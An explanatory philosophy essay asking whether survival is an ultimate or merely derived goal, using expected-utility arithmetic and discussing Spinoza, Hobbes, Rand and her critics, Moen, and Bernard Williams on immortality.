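# Survival as an ultimate goal, and revising goals after unexpected outcomes

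## Ultimate goals, derived goals and how priorities are calculated

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Philosophers distinguish an agent's ultimate goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its derived goals, which it wants only because it expects them to serve other goals. If someone plans to take a train to visit a friend, taking the train is a derived goal, and they lose their reason to take it if the friend cancels.

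Survival is hard to classify as an ultimate or a derived goal. It is a derived goal for nearly everyone, because almost every plan requires the planner to stay alive for a while. But many people also seem to want to go on living whether or not they have plans, and some philosophers hold that all other goals get their value from survival.

That leaves two questions. Should a rational agent want to survive for the sake of surviving, or only for what survival makes possible? And how should an agent with explicit goals recalculate its priorities when events don't turn out as it expected? Only derived goals should gain or lose priority as the facts change, so what an agent should do about its own survival after a bad surprise depends on whether survival was an ultimate or a derived goal.

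### Ends and means

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle observed that bridle-making serves riding, riding serves military strategy, and strategy aims at victory. He argued that such a chain has to stop, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, their desire would be "empty and vain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a modern version, in which a questioner keeps asking why each thing is good. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing in question just is good.

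This argument gives each chain a stopping point, but it does not show that all chains stop at the same one, or that any of them stops at survival. Aristotle left room for several final ends. He also noticed that people can want a thing both for itself and for the sake of something else. They would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even if nothing came of them, but they also choose them for the sake of happiness. They want wealth and flutes only for their use. Survival could be wanted in both ways, as honour is. A novelist may want to live in order to finish a book and also simply want to live. To find out whether survival is an ultimate goal for her, one has to ask whether she would still want to live without the book or any other such reason.

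A derived goal typically disappears when a person learns that it will not serve the goal behind it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume called the willing of a means "only secondary", because he stops caring about an action once he learns that it will not produce the effect he wanted. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A driver pockets the car keys to go and buy chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, and takes the keys out again. People do this easily in daily life, but Yudkowsky complains that when they theorise about goals, they treat a usual means as though they had committed themselves to it permanently.

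The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a reference article for AI researchers, states that no one knows whether humans have ultimate goals clearly distinct from their derived ones. The distinction is exact in a mathematical model or a designed system, but it only approximates a person's goals, sometimes poorly.

### Utility and expected utility

An agent usually has to compare actions without knowing how they will turn out. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers more. LessWrong's *Utility function* explains that an agent pursuing chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream, not utility, which only measures how strongly the agent wants it compared with other things.

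The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

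If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. For example, we can't work out what risk of death someone should accept for a fortune just from knowing that they would rather live than be rich.

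Expected utility theory is used here as a theory of how agents should choose, so it can be right even where people choose differently. It does not tell agents what to want. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who would rather die than let his child die, and the theory treats his preference like any other. An agent can therefore give survival a large value, a small one or none. The theory is disputed even as a normative one. The companion article, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four serious challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

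### A rule without derived goals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design for an artificial intelligence that would benefit people, Yudkowsky (2001) turned these ideas into a rule for a whole goal system. A goal system consists of an agent's ultimate goals and the rules for calculating priorities from those goals and the agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky called ultimate goals "supergoals", derived goals "subgoals" and value "desirability".

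The rule has two steps. To value a state of the world, take each ultimate goal, multiply how far that state fulfils it by the weight of the goal, and add up the results:

D(state) = fulfilment of goal 1 × weight of goal 1 + fulfilment of goal 2 × weight of goal 2 + …

To value an action, multiply the desirability of every state it might produce by the probability that it will produce that state, and add again:

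D(action) = probability of state 1 × D(state 1) + probability of state 2 × D(state 2) + …

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. This is expected utility with a particular utility function, a weighted sum over goals. (Where the possible states form a continuum, an integral replaces the second sum.)

Derived goals do not appear in the calculation. Yudkowsky's later essay illustrates this with a sick sister who has a 90% chance of living if she is given penicillin and a 30% chance if she is not. If her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The calculation assigns no utility to giving penicillin itself, which matters only because it changes her chance of living. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would withhold it without any change in what they wanted.

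Agents use derived goals because no real agent can trace every action through to every possible end state. A derived goal is a stored intermediate result. If getting into the car usually leads to the shop, a planner can work out how to get into the car without planning the rest of the trip. This shortcut works only while getting into the car still leads to the shop. Someone who wants to drive there would not get in by ripping the door off, because that could leave the car unfit to drive.

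LessWrong's short article on instrumental goals warns that adding the value of derived goals to the value of the ultimate goals they serve may count the same value twice. If survival matters to an agent only because it allows the agent to raise a child, then all the value lies in the child's upbringing, and survival adds no more. Yudkowsky explained in *Fake Utility Functions* that the "super" in "supergoal" had meant "parent", the source from which other goals derive, though some readers took the word to mean a goal that overrides all the rest. He also explained that a utility function may have any number of terms.

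If survival is one weighted goal among several, the rule can't give it absolute priority. However heavily survival is weighted, the agent will accept a small enough risk of death for enough of something else. An agent that refuses all such trades needs a different kind of rule.

### The example in numbers

*Creating Friendly AI* illustrates how a goal's value passes to the means of achieving it. Doing A is worth 23.75 to an agent and not doing it is worth 8.94, so the agent does A. The difference, 14.81, is the value that passes to anything that would help bring A about. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E becomes a derived goal worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29.

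Then B, one of the outcomes that made A attractive, loses value and falls to 10. The agent has to do the sums again:

| | Before | After B falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing A | 23.75 | 19.00 |
| Not doing A | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| Net desirability of A | 14.81 | 10.06 |
| Event E (83% chance of leading to A) | 12.29 | 8.35 |

The decision about A doesn't change, because 19 is still greater than 8.94. But E has lost about a third of its value. If bringing about E has drawbacks totalling 10 in the same units, it was worthwhile before the change but no longer is. If the value of doing A had dropped below 8.94, A's net desirability would have become negative, and E would have become something to prevent. E's lower value follows from the links, so no one needs to tell the agent to care less about E.

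Multiplying by 0.83 assumes that A cannot come about without E, which Yudkowsky covers with "all else being equal". If A already had a 50% chance of coming about, E would add only 33 percentage points, and E's derived value would be 4.89.

The same arithmetic shows the difference between survival as a derived goal and survival as an ultimate goal. In an invented example, a builder's only ultimate goal is to finish a bridge, which is worth 10. One method is certain to finish the bridge but kills the builder. Another is perfectly safe but has only a 70% chance of success. The deadly method scores 10 and the safe one 7, so the builder chooses the deadly one. If survival is a second ultimate goal with a weight of 4, the safe method scores 11 and the deadly one still scores 10, so the builder chooses the safe one.

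If a flood makes the bridge impossible before work starts, staying alive becomes worth nothing to the builder who wanted only the bridge, because it had value only while the bridge needed a builder. Dying is also worth nothing to that builder. Staying alive is still worth 4 to the builder who also wanted to survive.

### Three claims about survival

People who say survival is the ultimate goal may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

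They may mean that agents do in fact seek survival above all else. Observation can count against this claim. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck is a counterexample to the universal version. Evidence for the claim is harder to interpret, because a derived goal can look unconditional to an observer. Yudkowsky's example is a traveller who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early. The traveller can't foresee every delay, and losing the ticket is worse than wasting half an hour, so the habit is worth keeping even on days when it seems pointless. An agent might guard its life just as consistently for the same sort of reason, so its caution alone would not show that it wanted survival for its own sake.

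Or they may mean that the concept of value depends on life, so that nothing could be good or bad if nothing were alive. The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand argued this in an essay excerpted in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *The Objectivist Ethics*. This claim is about what makes valuing possible. On its face, it leaves open what any living thing should value most, just as chess requires a board but players do not play in order to preserve it.

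The remaining claim is that agents ought to put survival first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) similarly separates descriptive from normative claims about self-interest. Psychological egoism holds that each person's one ultimate aim is her own welfare, while ethical and rational egoism hold that she ought to maximise her self-interest. Either kind of claim could be true without the other. Welfare also differs from survival, as painful terminal illnesses show. Hume also kept fact and obligation apart. He counted "the love of life" among the instincts originally implanted in human nature, but in the same few pages he denied that it would be contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease.

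Calling survival an ultimate goal is a much weaker claim than calling it the supreme one. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, reproduced in the encyclopedia article on intrinsic value, begins with life but also includes knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and much else. What is good for someone is also not always good overall. The same article points out that a villain's health may be good for the villain and still be a bad thing.

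### What is supposed to survive

The word "survival" may refer to the organism, the person or the agent's goals, and one may survive when another does not. A body in a permanent coma is still a living organism, but on most views the person is gone. A founder's goals may outlive her in the institution she built. If a drug or indoctrination completely replaced someone's values, they would go on living but lose their earlier goals.

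Yudkowsky argued that self-concern is not built into having goals. If it arose simply because a goal system can represent itself, one would expect the goal system to value itself. Humans instead value the whole human, which Yudkowsky attributed to natural selection acting on the whole human as the unit that reproduces. A designed mind would find many of its own parts useful, as Yudkowsky finds a computer useful, without making any of them an ultimate goal.

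One way to test why an agent wants to survive is to offer it a replacement that will pursue the same goals equally well. An agent that values its survival only as a means to those goals has no reason to refuse, unless the goals require its own existence. If it objects even though they don't, it wants something about itself to continue, and one can ask whether that is its body, memories or character.

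Even within a single life, survival has more than one meaning. Touchstone (2018), in *On Life and Value within Objectivist Ethics*, separates life as a person lives it from moment to moment from life as a whole. An operation that could kill a patient today, but would add ten years if it succeeded, threatens the first and may be best for the second. Rand's readers also disagree about what she meant. According to *Updates to Stanford Encylopedia of Philosophy Entry on Ayn Rand*, a commentary on that entry, the entry allows three readings of her ultimate value: bare survival, survival "qua man" (the kind of life proper to a human being) and happiness. If a prisoner could save his life by betraying everyone he loves, he should do so on the first reading but not on the other two.

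## Arguments that survival is the ultimate goal

Baruch Spinoza made the broadest claim for survival in his *Ethics* (1677), arguing that each thing, as far as it can, strives to persevere in its being (Part III, Proposition 6), and that this striving is the thing's essence (Proposition 7). His premise was that only something outside a thing can destroy it. He reasoned that whatever makes a thing what it is can't also work against it, so the thing must resist destruction.

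The conclusion goes further than the premise. If nothing in a stone tends to destroy it, the stone won't destroy itself, but it need not make any effort to last. The premise is also doubtful, because a candle seems to use itself up once lit.

In Part IV, on how people should live, Spinoza called the striving to preserve oneself the first and only foundation of virtue (corollary to Proposition 22). He then argued that no one strives to preserve himself for the sake of anything else (Proposition 25), because a person's striving comes from his own essence, not from that of another thing. If people did preserve themselves for some further end, that end would be the foundation of virtue, which Spinoza thought he had already ruled out.

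Part III of Spinoza's *Ethics* supports the claim that agents seek survival, and Part IV adds that they ought to. Spinoza also came close to claiming that value depends on life, since he thought we call things good because we strive for them.

If everyone strives to survive, suicide needs explaining. Spinoza replied that outside causes always overcome people who kill themselves. Someone else might twist a man's hand so that the sword he is holding points at his heart. A tyrant's order might lead a man to choose a lesser evil over a greater one, as when Seneca opened his veins. Or hidden causes might alter a person's imagination and body. But Seneca seems to have chosen something that mattered more than staying alive, and if hidden causes can explain every suicide, no suicide could count against the theory.

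When Spinoza wrote that people strive to preserve their being, he meant something closer to a reasoning person than to an organism. He suggested that a body can die without becoming a corpse, and gave the example of a Spanish poet who forgot his past life after an illness and no longer believed that he had written his own plays. He also denied that reason would advise someone to save his life by treachery.

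Thomas Hobbes is often read as arguing that survival is the ultimate goal. In *De Cive* (1642) he made a claim about what people want, writing that they shun death by an impulse of nature as strong as the one that moves a stone downward. In *Leviathan* (1651) he made a claim about what people should do, defining a law of nature as a rule of reason that forbids a man to do what would destroy his life.

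In *Leviathan*, Hobbes denies that there is any ultimate aim or greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers described. He thought happiness was a continual progress from one desire to the next. On that view, survival matters because a dead person can't satisfy any desires, so it seems to be a derived goal. In *De Homine* (1658), he called self-preservation the greatest good for each person, but added that the pains of life can lead people to count death among the goods. Hobbes therefore supports the claim that people usually put survival first, and advises those who do, but he does not show that survival is everyone's ultimate goal.

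### Ayn Rand's argument

Ayn Rand tried to get to survival from the concept of value itself. She presented the argument at the University of Wisconsin in 1961, in the paper that the Ayn Rand Lexicon reproduces. It is the foundation of Objectivism, her philosophical system. In outline it runs:

1. A value is something that someone acts to gain or keep.
2. Nothing is a value unless it is a value to someone who faces an alternative, so that acting makes a difference.
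3. Only living things face the fundamental alternative of existence or non-existence. Matter changes its form but never stops existing, whereas a life ends unless the organism acts to sustain it.
4. So only living things can have values.
5. A chain of means has to stop at something that is an end in itself.
6. All the automatic functions of an organism serve one goal, keeping it alive, and life is the only end in itself.
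7. So each organism's own life is its ultimate value, and whatever furthers that life is good for it.
8. Plants and animals pursue their own lives automatically. People don't, so a person who chooses to live ought to find out what human life requires and do it.

Rand began with a claim about what makes value possible and ended with one about what people ought to do, and she meant the biology in premise 6 to connect the two. She was not claiming that people always seek survival. Ole Martin Moen points out in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (2012) that if they did, they would not need an ethics that requires it.

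Premise 5 is Aristotle's argument about chains of means, which doesn't show that every chain has the same final end. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, asks why there couldn't be two or more ends in themselves. J. Charles King, whose objections Touchstone discusses, went further and denied that a system of values needs an ultimate value.

### Goals and side effects

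Huemer also rejects the claim that value requires an alternative. If you were going to receive a million dollars tomorrow whatever you did, the money would still be worth having. You couldn't choose whether to get it, but Huemer thinks this only shows that "good" does not mean "worth choosing".

He is also unpersuaded that only living things can cease to exist, since fire can destroy a house. The matter in the house survives, but so does the matter in a dead animal. Other things also depend on what they do to continue existing. A storm cloud will eventually disappear if it stops absorbing water vapour, yet it would be odd to conclude that water vapour is good for the cloud.

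Rand needs to distinguish an organism keeping itself alive from a cloud keeping itself going. But she explained in a footnote that she called an organism's automatic functions "goal-directed" only in the sense that they result in its preservation. As Huemer notes, these functions have many other results, including body heat and copies of the organism's genes (evolutionary arguments usually start from the genes). Nor is a result necessarily a goal, since rain results in mud and no one thinks mud is a cloud's goal.

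Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand, offered a better answer in a 1977 letter to the philosopher Robert Nozick, published on the website Check Your Premises. A heartbeat circulates blood and also makes a sound. Circulation benefits the organism and the sound doesn't, which is partly why we call circulation the heart's function. Binswanger argued that all goals work this way. He thought nobody could distinguish an action's goal from its other effects without referring to the agent's life.

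This works well for hearts but is less convincing for people. Someone who plans suicide is plainly pursuing a goal, and we can distinguish that goal from side effects such as the footprints he leaves on the way to the bridge. He would look for another bridge if that one were closed, but he would change nothing if the ground were too hard for footprints. We can therefore identify his goal by what he adjusts his actions to bring about, without asking whether it is good for him. Binswanger could insist that nothing harmful to life counts as a goal, but then "all goals serve life" would be true by definition, and we could not use it to decide what to pursue.

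### The indestructible robot

Rand asked her readers to imagine "an immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. She concluded that it could have no values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

Nozick criticised Ayn Rand's argument in *On the Randian Argument* (1971). According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a hostile summary by a defender of Rand, he asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) presents his objection as a charge that Rand's argument is circular because it assumes what she had to show, that a non-living thing can't be harmed. Real robots also break down, sometimes because they fail to act, so they would seem to have values by Rand's test.

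Nozick asked why the robot couldn't read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find it convincing and act on its values. Binswanger replied in his letter that the robot's movements would still not aim at anything, because their outcome would make no difference to it. He added that the example rules out the robot feeling pleasure or pain.

But if the robot feels nothing and wants nothing, we don't need its indestructibility to explain why it has no values. Huemer considers three versions of the robot. The first isn't conscious and has no values, which suggests that value depends on consciousness. The second is conscious but has no feelings, desires or moral beliefs. It has no values either, which suggests that value depends on those. The third is still immortal, but it loves classical music and has close friends and strong political convictions. Huemer thinks it obviously has values.

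Moen also considers a robot that must act to avoid destruction but can't feel anything. It is only moving things around, and it has no reason to care whether it continues to exist. An indestructible robot with human emotions, however, would have a reason not to burn down its house. Destructibility is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for having values.

An Objectivist might object that feelings evolved to keep organisms alive, so an indestructible being couldn't have them. Moen replies that such a being could have feelings even if they were useless to it. He also gives an example with an ordinary human, a patient who can pay $5 for an anaesthetic before an operation. Without it the pain will be excruciating, but the operation will turn out the same because the nurses will strap the patient down and the surgeon will wear earplugs. The patient has a good reason to pay, even though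 the anaesthetic won't affect their chance of survival.

Even *Conjectures and Refutations* concedes that the robot argument is weak, because such a robot would break the laws of physics. It still maintains that living things can have problems and rocks can't. That distinction is reasonable, but a being can have problems other than dying, as the patient does.

### From a precondition to a goal

Rand claimed that only living things can have values. Nozick replied that even if this is true, it doesn't follow that life is a value. He tried to fill the gap with the premise that having values is itself valuable, which would make anything necessary for having them valuable too.

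He then gave a counterexample. People value a cure for cancer only because people get cancer, so if whatever makes a value possible is valuable, cancer is valuable. Restricting the principle to what is necessary for *all* values would exclude cancer. But on Rand's own account, only something mortal and destructible could have values. A defender of survival who adopts the narrower principle must therefore accept the strange conclusions that mortality is a value and that it is a value not to have achieved all one's values yet.

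The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler version of the same mistake. Sexual desire exists because it leads people to reproduce, but it doesn't follow that people should satisfy it only when they want children. Even if the need to survive gave rise to all our values, our goals could still be something other than survival.

Defenders of Rand have several answers. *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values*, a discussion of a book on Rand's ethics, argues that Nozick's example relies on misreading her as saying only that one has to be alive to value anything. On the paper's reading, she meant that each kind of organism has a particular way of living, with requirements such as physical health, and that an organism that neglects them gradually impairs itself and eventually dies. The philosopher Irfan Khawaja, whom Moen quotes, makes the related argument that life explains why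 there are practical requirements at all.

This is a better reading of Rand, and it explains how something can be good or bad for an organism as a matter of fact. Too little water is bad for a plant whether or not anyone thinks so. But these are requirements for staying alive, so they apply to someone who has that aim. The question was whether everyone should have it as their ultimate aim.

Conjectures and Refutations tries to close this gap by arguing that life is hard to maintain, so anyone who doesn't choose to maintain it has effectively chosen death. Moen answers that people can decline to make something their ultimate value without choosing its opposite. Otherwise a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the ultimate value, could accuse Rand of choosing pain. Hedonists have good reason to dread death, since it would end all their pleasure, and Kantians and utilitarians also stay alive without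 treating survival as their ultimate value.

Binswanger considered a similar objection, that a person who has done enough to stay alive can spend his spare time on something else. He replied that there is no spare time where life is concerned, because every pursuit uses energy and resources and so either helps a person live or gets in the way. Ten minutes of an anti-life pursuit need not kill anyone, but like an unhealthy habit, it can weaken a person or add to the risk of death.

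He may be right that every choice affects survival. But every choice also affects how much money a person has, and that doesn't make money the measure of all choices. His reply shows that survival is always relevant, but someone who wanted to survive only for the sake of something else could accept that.

A stronger Objectivist answer, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that consistently pursuing any ultimate end other than survival would lead to death. This seems false of most ends. A woman whose only ultimate goal is the greatest happiness of the greatest number should eat, sleep and avoid danger, because she can't help anyone once she is dead. She will die for her goal only in the unusual case where dying serves it better. The philosopher Eric Mack similarly argued against Rand that someone could consistently regard survival as a means to a life devoted to God, the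 common good or the environment.

The most extreme case is Nozick's suggestion that someone might want to maximise death. In emails that Conjectures and Refutations reproduces, Elliot Temple, another defender of Rand, replied that killing everything in the universe would require space travel, and therefore peace and capitalism, so this person would have to live like an Objectivist for the next million years. This clever argument supports the other side, because if even someone who wants universal death must stay alive and prosper for that long, then survival is useful for almost any goal, and agents' pursuit of it is very weak evidence that they want it for its own sake.

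Touchstone instead defends life's ultimate status by appealing to mortality. She argues that if a being could live forever, life would be a foundation for its other values and a means to them, but there would be no ultimate end, and so no ultimate value, because only a mortal being has a whole life to value.

Her own illustration makes this hard to accept. She compares a being that could live for ever with one that can live at most ten years, and gives each a 10% yearly rate of accidental death. Her formula for expected life adds up 1/(1 + r)ᵗ for each year t, where r is the death rate:

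| Accidental death rate | Could live for ever | Ten years at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 6.14 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 9.47 years |

The safer rate adds 90 years to the first being's expected life and only about three to the second's, so the first, which is potentially immortal, has far more to gain from protecting itself. Touchstone's conclusion seems to depend on two different senses of "end", the last moment of a life and the aim of living it.

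Huemer points out another missing step in Rand's argument. Even if life were the only thing good for each person, it wouldn't follow that each person should pursue only his own. An altruist could accept the premise and try to protect everyone's life. To rule this out, Rand has to assume that people should always do what is good for themselves, which is the egoism she set out to prove.

### The choice to live

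Rand did not think anyone has a duty to stay alive. In a later essay, *Causality Versus Duty*, she wrote that ethics gives principles of action to a person who chooses to live, and that if he doesn't, "nature will take its course". Binswanger told Nozick that every "must" in her ethics is conditional. You must eat if you want to survive, and you must work if you want to eat. The choice to live comes before morality, so no one can say that a person ought to make it.

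If a person makes life a value by choosing it, Rand no longer has to show that a precondition of valuing is automatically valuable. This removes one objection but greatly weakens the conclusion. If survival is the ultimate goal only of people who have chosen it as such, someone who chose otherwise has made no mistake.

Moen calls this the problem of subjectivity. A suicide terrorist hasn't chosen to live, so he would seem to have no obligations, including the obligation not to kill his victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Rand can't easily avoid this problem by saying that people ought to choose life, because she would then be deriving an "ought" from another "ought", and not from facts about living things as she had hoped.

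Moen examines several attempts to solve the problem, including Douglas Rasmussen's. Rasmussen denies that life's value depends on a choice and holds that life is valuable because of what it is. In *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he links this approach to a life-based view of natural purposes and to a reply to Nozick that he and Douglas Den Uyl published in 1978. Moen replies that we might learn from biology what our bodies tend towards, but we are not obliged to do whatever they prompt us to do.

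Nathaniel Branden, Rand's collaborator for many years, argued that acting while rejecting life as one's standard is a contradiction, since acting requires being alive. Moen is willing to grant that anyone who acts must value life to some extent, but a person can do that and still value something else more. A hedonist, for example, can value life but value pleasure more, without contradiction.

Allan Gotthelf agreed that nothing makes the choice to live necessary, but denied that it is therefore optional. On his account, the choice between vanilla and chocolate ice cream is optional because either would serve some purpose we already have, whereas there is no prior purpose that living and dying would both serve. He also observed that a person normally still exists after making an optional choice, but someone who chooses not to live doesn't. Moen finds this use of "optional" too narrow. A patient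 considering euthanasia seems to have an option, though one outcome is death, and people can choose an ultimate value other than life and live for decades afterwards.

Touchstone doubts that the choice to live could come wholly before morality. Rand held that to think is to choose life, and she counted rationality as a virtue. If choosing life takes a virtue, and a person has to keep choosing it all her life, it looks like a moral choice. That may be the better interpretation of Rand, but it leads back to the question of why one ought to choose life.

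### Survival or flourishing

Rand usually wrote that the standard of value is man's survival "qua man", meaning as a rational being over a whole lifetime. Her followers disagree about what "qua man" adds. In *A Philosophy for Living on Earth*, Peter Saint-André (1993) identifies two main camps. David Kelley holds that survival is the standard, and that every part of a good life must somehow improve a person's chances of survival. Rasmussen and Den Uyl hold that the standard is flourishing, the translation many philosophers now prefer for Aristotle's *eudaimonia*.

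Kelley's side agrees that people should have friends, enjoy art and respect themselves, but holds that they need these things to survive, because people stay alive by using their minds and these things keep the mind working. This theory can be tested, at least in principle, and Saint-André suggests finding out who lives longest and studying what they value. But he thinks it is unclear how anyone would prove such broad claims about what keeps people alive. He notes that many people live to old age without organising their lives around long-term goals, and that life expectancy in communist Eastern Europe was not much lower than in the West, though he thinks people there were unhappy.

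The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further problems for the survival reading of Rand. Stalin and Mao stayed alive by terror, and many ordinary criminals live long lives at other people's expense. If happiness is only a means to survival, a long unhappy life is better than a slightly shorter happy one. Rand's own heroes risk death for the things that make their lives worth living.

Binswanger would presumably reply to cases like Stalin's that a principle can be right even if some people who break it are lucky. He wrote that if people could foresee all the consequences of their actions, they could do whatever was best for their own lives. Since they can't, they need general principles about what human beings require, much as a doctor uses general knowledge of human health to treat one patient. This reasonably explains why someone whose goal is survival should normally follow rules,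 but not why a dictator with good evidence that terror is keeping him alive should give it up.

The flourishing reading handles these examples easily, but Huemer identifies a different problem with it. Rand's argument began with existence and non-existence, so it could establish at most the value of literally staying alive. If "life" means the life proper to a rational being from the beginning, then the premises about all living things are false, since an amoeba has no such life. If the meaning changes partway through, the argument is invalid.

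Rand also did not give an independent test of what is proper to a rational being. If the test is whether something keeps you alive, flourishing just means survival. If the test is whether something belongs to a proper human life, the definition is circular. If the test is something else, such as happiness, life is no longer the ultimate value.

The argument is about bare survival, but treating that as the ultimate goal leads to conclusions that most people, including Rand, would reject. The argument gives no reason to choose flourishing instead, though flourishing is a much more attractive goal and may be the right one for other reasons. If it is, survival would be a necessary part of it, and someone might reasonably prefer death to a life with no chance of the rest.

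### Life as the standard, happiness as the purpose

Moen thinks a distinction Rand drew can rescue some of her view. Rand wrote that happiness can be the purpose of ethics but not its standard. The purpose is what ultimately makes life worth living, while the standard is what a person should use to decide what to do, which for Rand was life.

He argues that happiness is the purpose, using cases where it conflicts with living longer. A prisoner due to be executed tomorrow can choose between lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. The prisoner should choose the injection, even though he would live longer if crucified. In another case, a patient has a disease that will kill her in two years but cause no pain until the last few days. A medicine would add two or three months, but it costs 75% of her salary and causes constant nausea. If the poverty and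 nausea are bad enough, she should refuse it.

Moen also thinks happiness is a better stopping point for justification. Rand had to ask people to choose life as their ultimate value, whereas anyone who can feel both happiness and suffering recognises, without having to choose, that happiness is better. So he thinks even the terrorist who hates life has something at stake.

Moen argues that happiness should not also be the standard, because people's feelings depend on what they already value. He describes a man who grew up believing that homosexuality is disgraceful and whose best friend comes out to him as gay. If the man goes by his feelings, he may lose a good friend for no reason. If he stays calm and reconsiders, his feelings may gradually change and he may keep the friendship. Leonard Peikoff, a close follower of Rand, similarly argued that choosing your values by what gives you pleasure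 amounts to choosing them by whatever you already value.

Moen suggests that people who organise their lives around what sustains life might become happier than people who pursue happiness directly. Similarly, an archer aims above the bull's-eye to hit it, and a jogger who runs for her health concentrates on getting up the hill. Moen acknowledges that whether people would become happier this way is a question for psychology.

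On this proposal, survival is a derived goal that people usually have good reason to treat as ultimate. A derived goal should change when the relevant facts change, just as the archer would lower his aim if he moved closer to the target. Moen holds that choosing to live is rational only if a person has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. On this view, a person who learns that this condition no longer holds should stop treating life as the standard.

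Moen's proposal is more plausible than Rand's argument largely because it gives up her conclusion. Some Objectivists would say she never held that conclusion in its bare form, and Moen thinks his view may have been hers. But he hasn't shown that happiness is the only thing worth living for. Someone might have a desire that doesn't depend on being alive, such as a desire to finish a piece of work even if finishing it brought more misery than joy. Bernard Williams called such desires categorical, and they can give a person a reason to stay alive.

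His examples also leave open whether survival has some value of its own. They show only that two more days of life are not worth dying on a cross for, and that a few more months may not be worth poverty and nausea. Someone who gave survival a modest weight alongside happiness would make the same choices. A better test would be extra life that brought no happiness or suffering and served no other goal, such as a year of dreamless sleep before death. Moen quotes the Rand scholar Darryl Wright, who thinks that "merely soldiering on as a physical organism has no independent value for us".

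## Arguments that survival is valuable only for something else

Bernard Williams thought people have reason to go on living because of the other things they want. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he started from an ordinary explanation that death is bad because it stops us getting what we desire. But some desires, which Williams called conditional, give no reason to avoid death. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to keep wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. That desire applies only to someone who is still alive, so it can't be a reason to stay alive. Nor can the desire to eat whenever one is hungry.

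Other desires help determine whether a person will be alive at all. Williams imagined someone who rationally considers suicide because he expects some evil, but decides to go on living. The desire that leads him to go on can't depend on assuming that he will, and Williams called such a desire categorical. Wanting to care for one's child or to travel the world could be one. Williams thought people usually live for many projects rather than a single big one, so someone who loses one of them may keep going because of the rest, or because of "the mere hope of other things".

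The philosopher Connie Rosati points out that two people can want the same thing in these different ways. One novelist wants to finish her book if she lives, and another wants to live so that she can finish it.

This distinction doesn't by itself show that survival is a derived goal. A plain desire to stay alive isn't conditional on being alive either, and Williams allowed that the desire that carries someone forward might be "general or inchoate". A man who badly wants to live but can't say what for may have a categorical desire for survival itself. Arguing against him requires considering what survival would be worth if he had lost every other desire.

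### Outliving one's desires

Williams took his example from an opera by Janáček. Elina Makropulos, a celebrated singer, has taken an elixir that lets her live for 300 years. By the end she is bored with everything, and she refuses a second dose. Williams thought the same would happen to anyone who lived long enough. Gorman reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Any categorical desire runs out in a finite time.
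2. There are only finitely many categorical desires that a person can pursue.
3. So someone who lives for ever and pursues them all will eventually have none left.
4. Someone with no categorical desires will become permanently and intolerably bored.
5. Someone in that state has no reason to live.
6. So an immortal person will eventually have no reason to live.

Finding new desires may not be enough to give a person reason to want to live for ever. Williams set two conditions: the person who lives for ever has to be her, and that life has to offer something to the desires she has now. If her character stays the same, she will use up what interests her. If it changes enough to supply completely new interests, she may have little reason today to look forward to that life.

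Aaron Smuts, whose objection Gorman discusses, thinks this requirement is too strict. Few people at sixty want exactly what they wanted at twenty, but their desires changed a few at a time, and they don't usually regret having lived to acquire the new ones. An immortal could keep changing in the same way.

Some desires may also never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) suggests that a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works is unlikely ever to finish or tire of it. The same may be true of friendship and self-improvement. An immortal might also forget having satisfied a desire and be able to pursue it again. According to Against Professional Philosophy's summary (2020), John Martin Fischer argues that many pleasures are repeatable. He thinks they become dull if repeated mechanically, but sees no good reason to think they would run out if well spaced.

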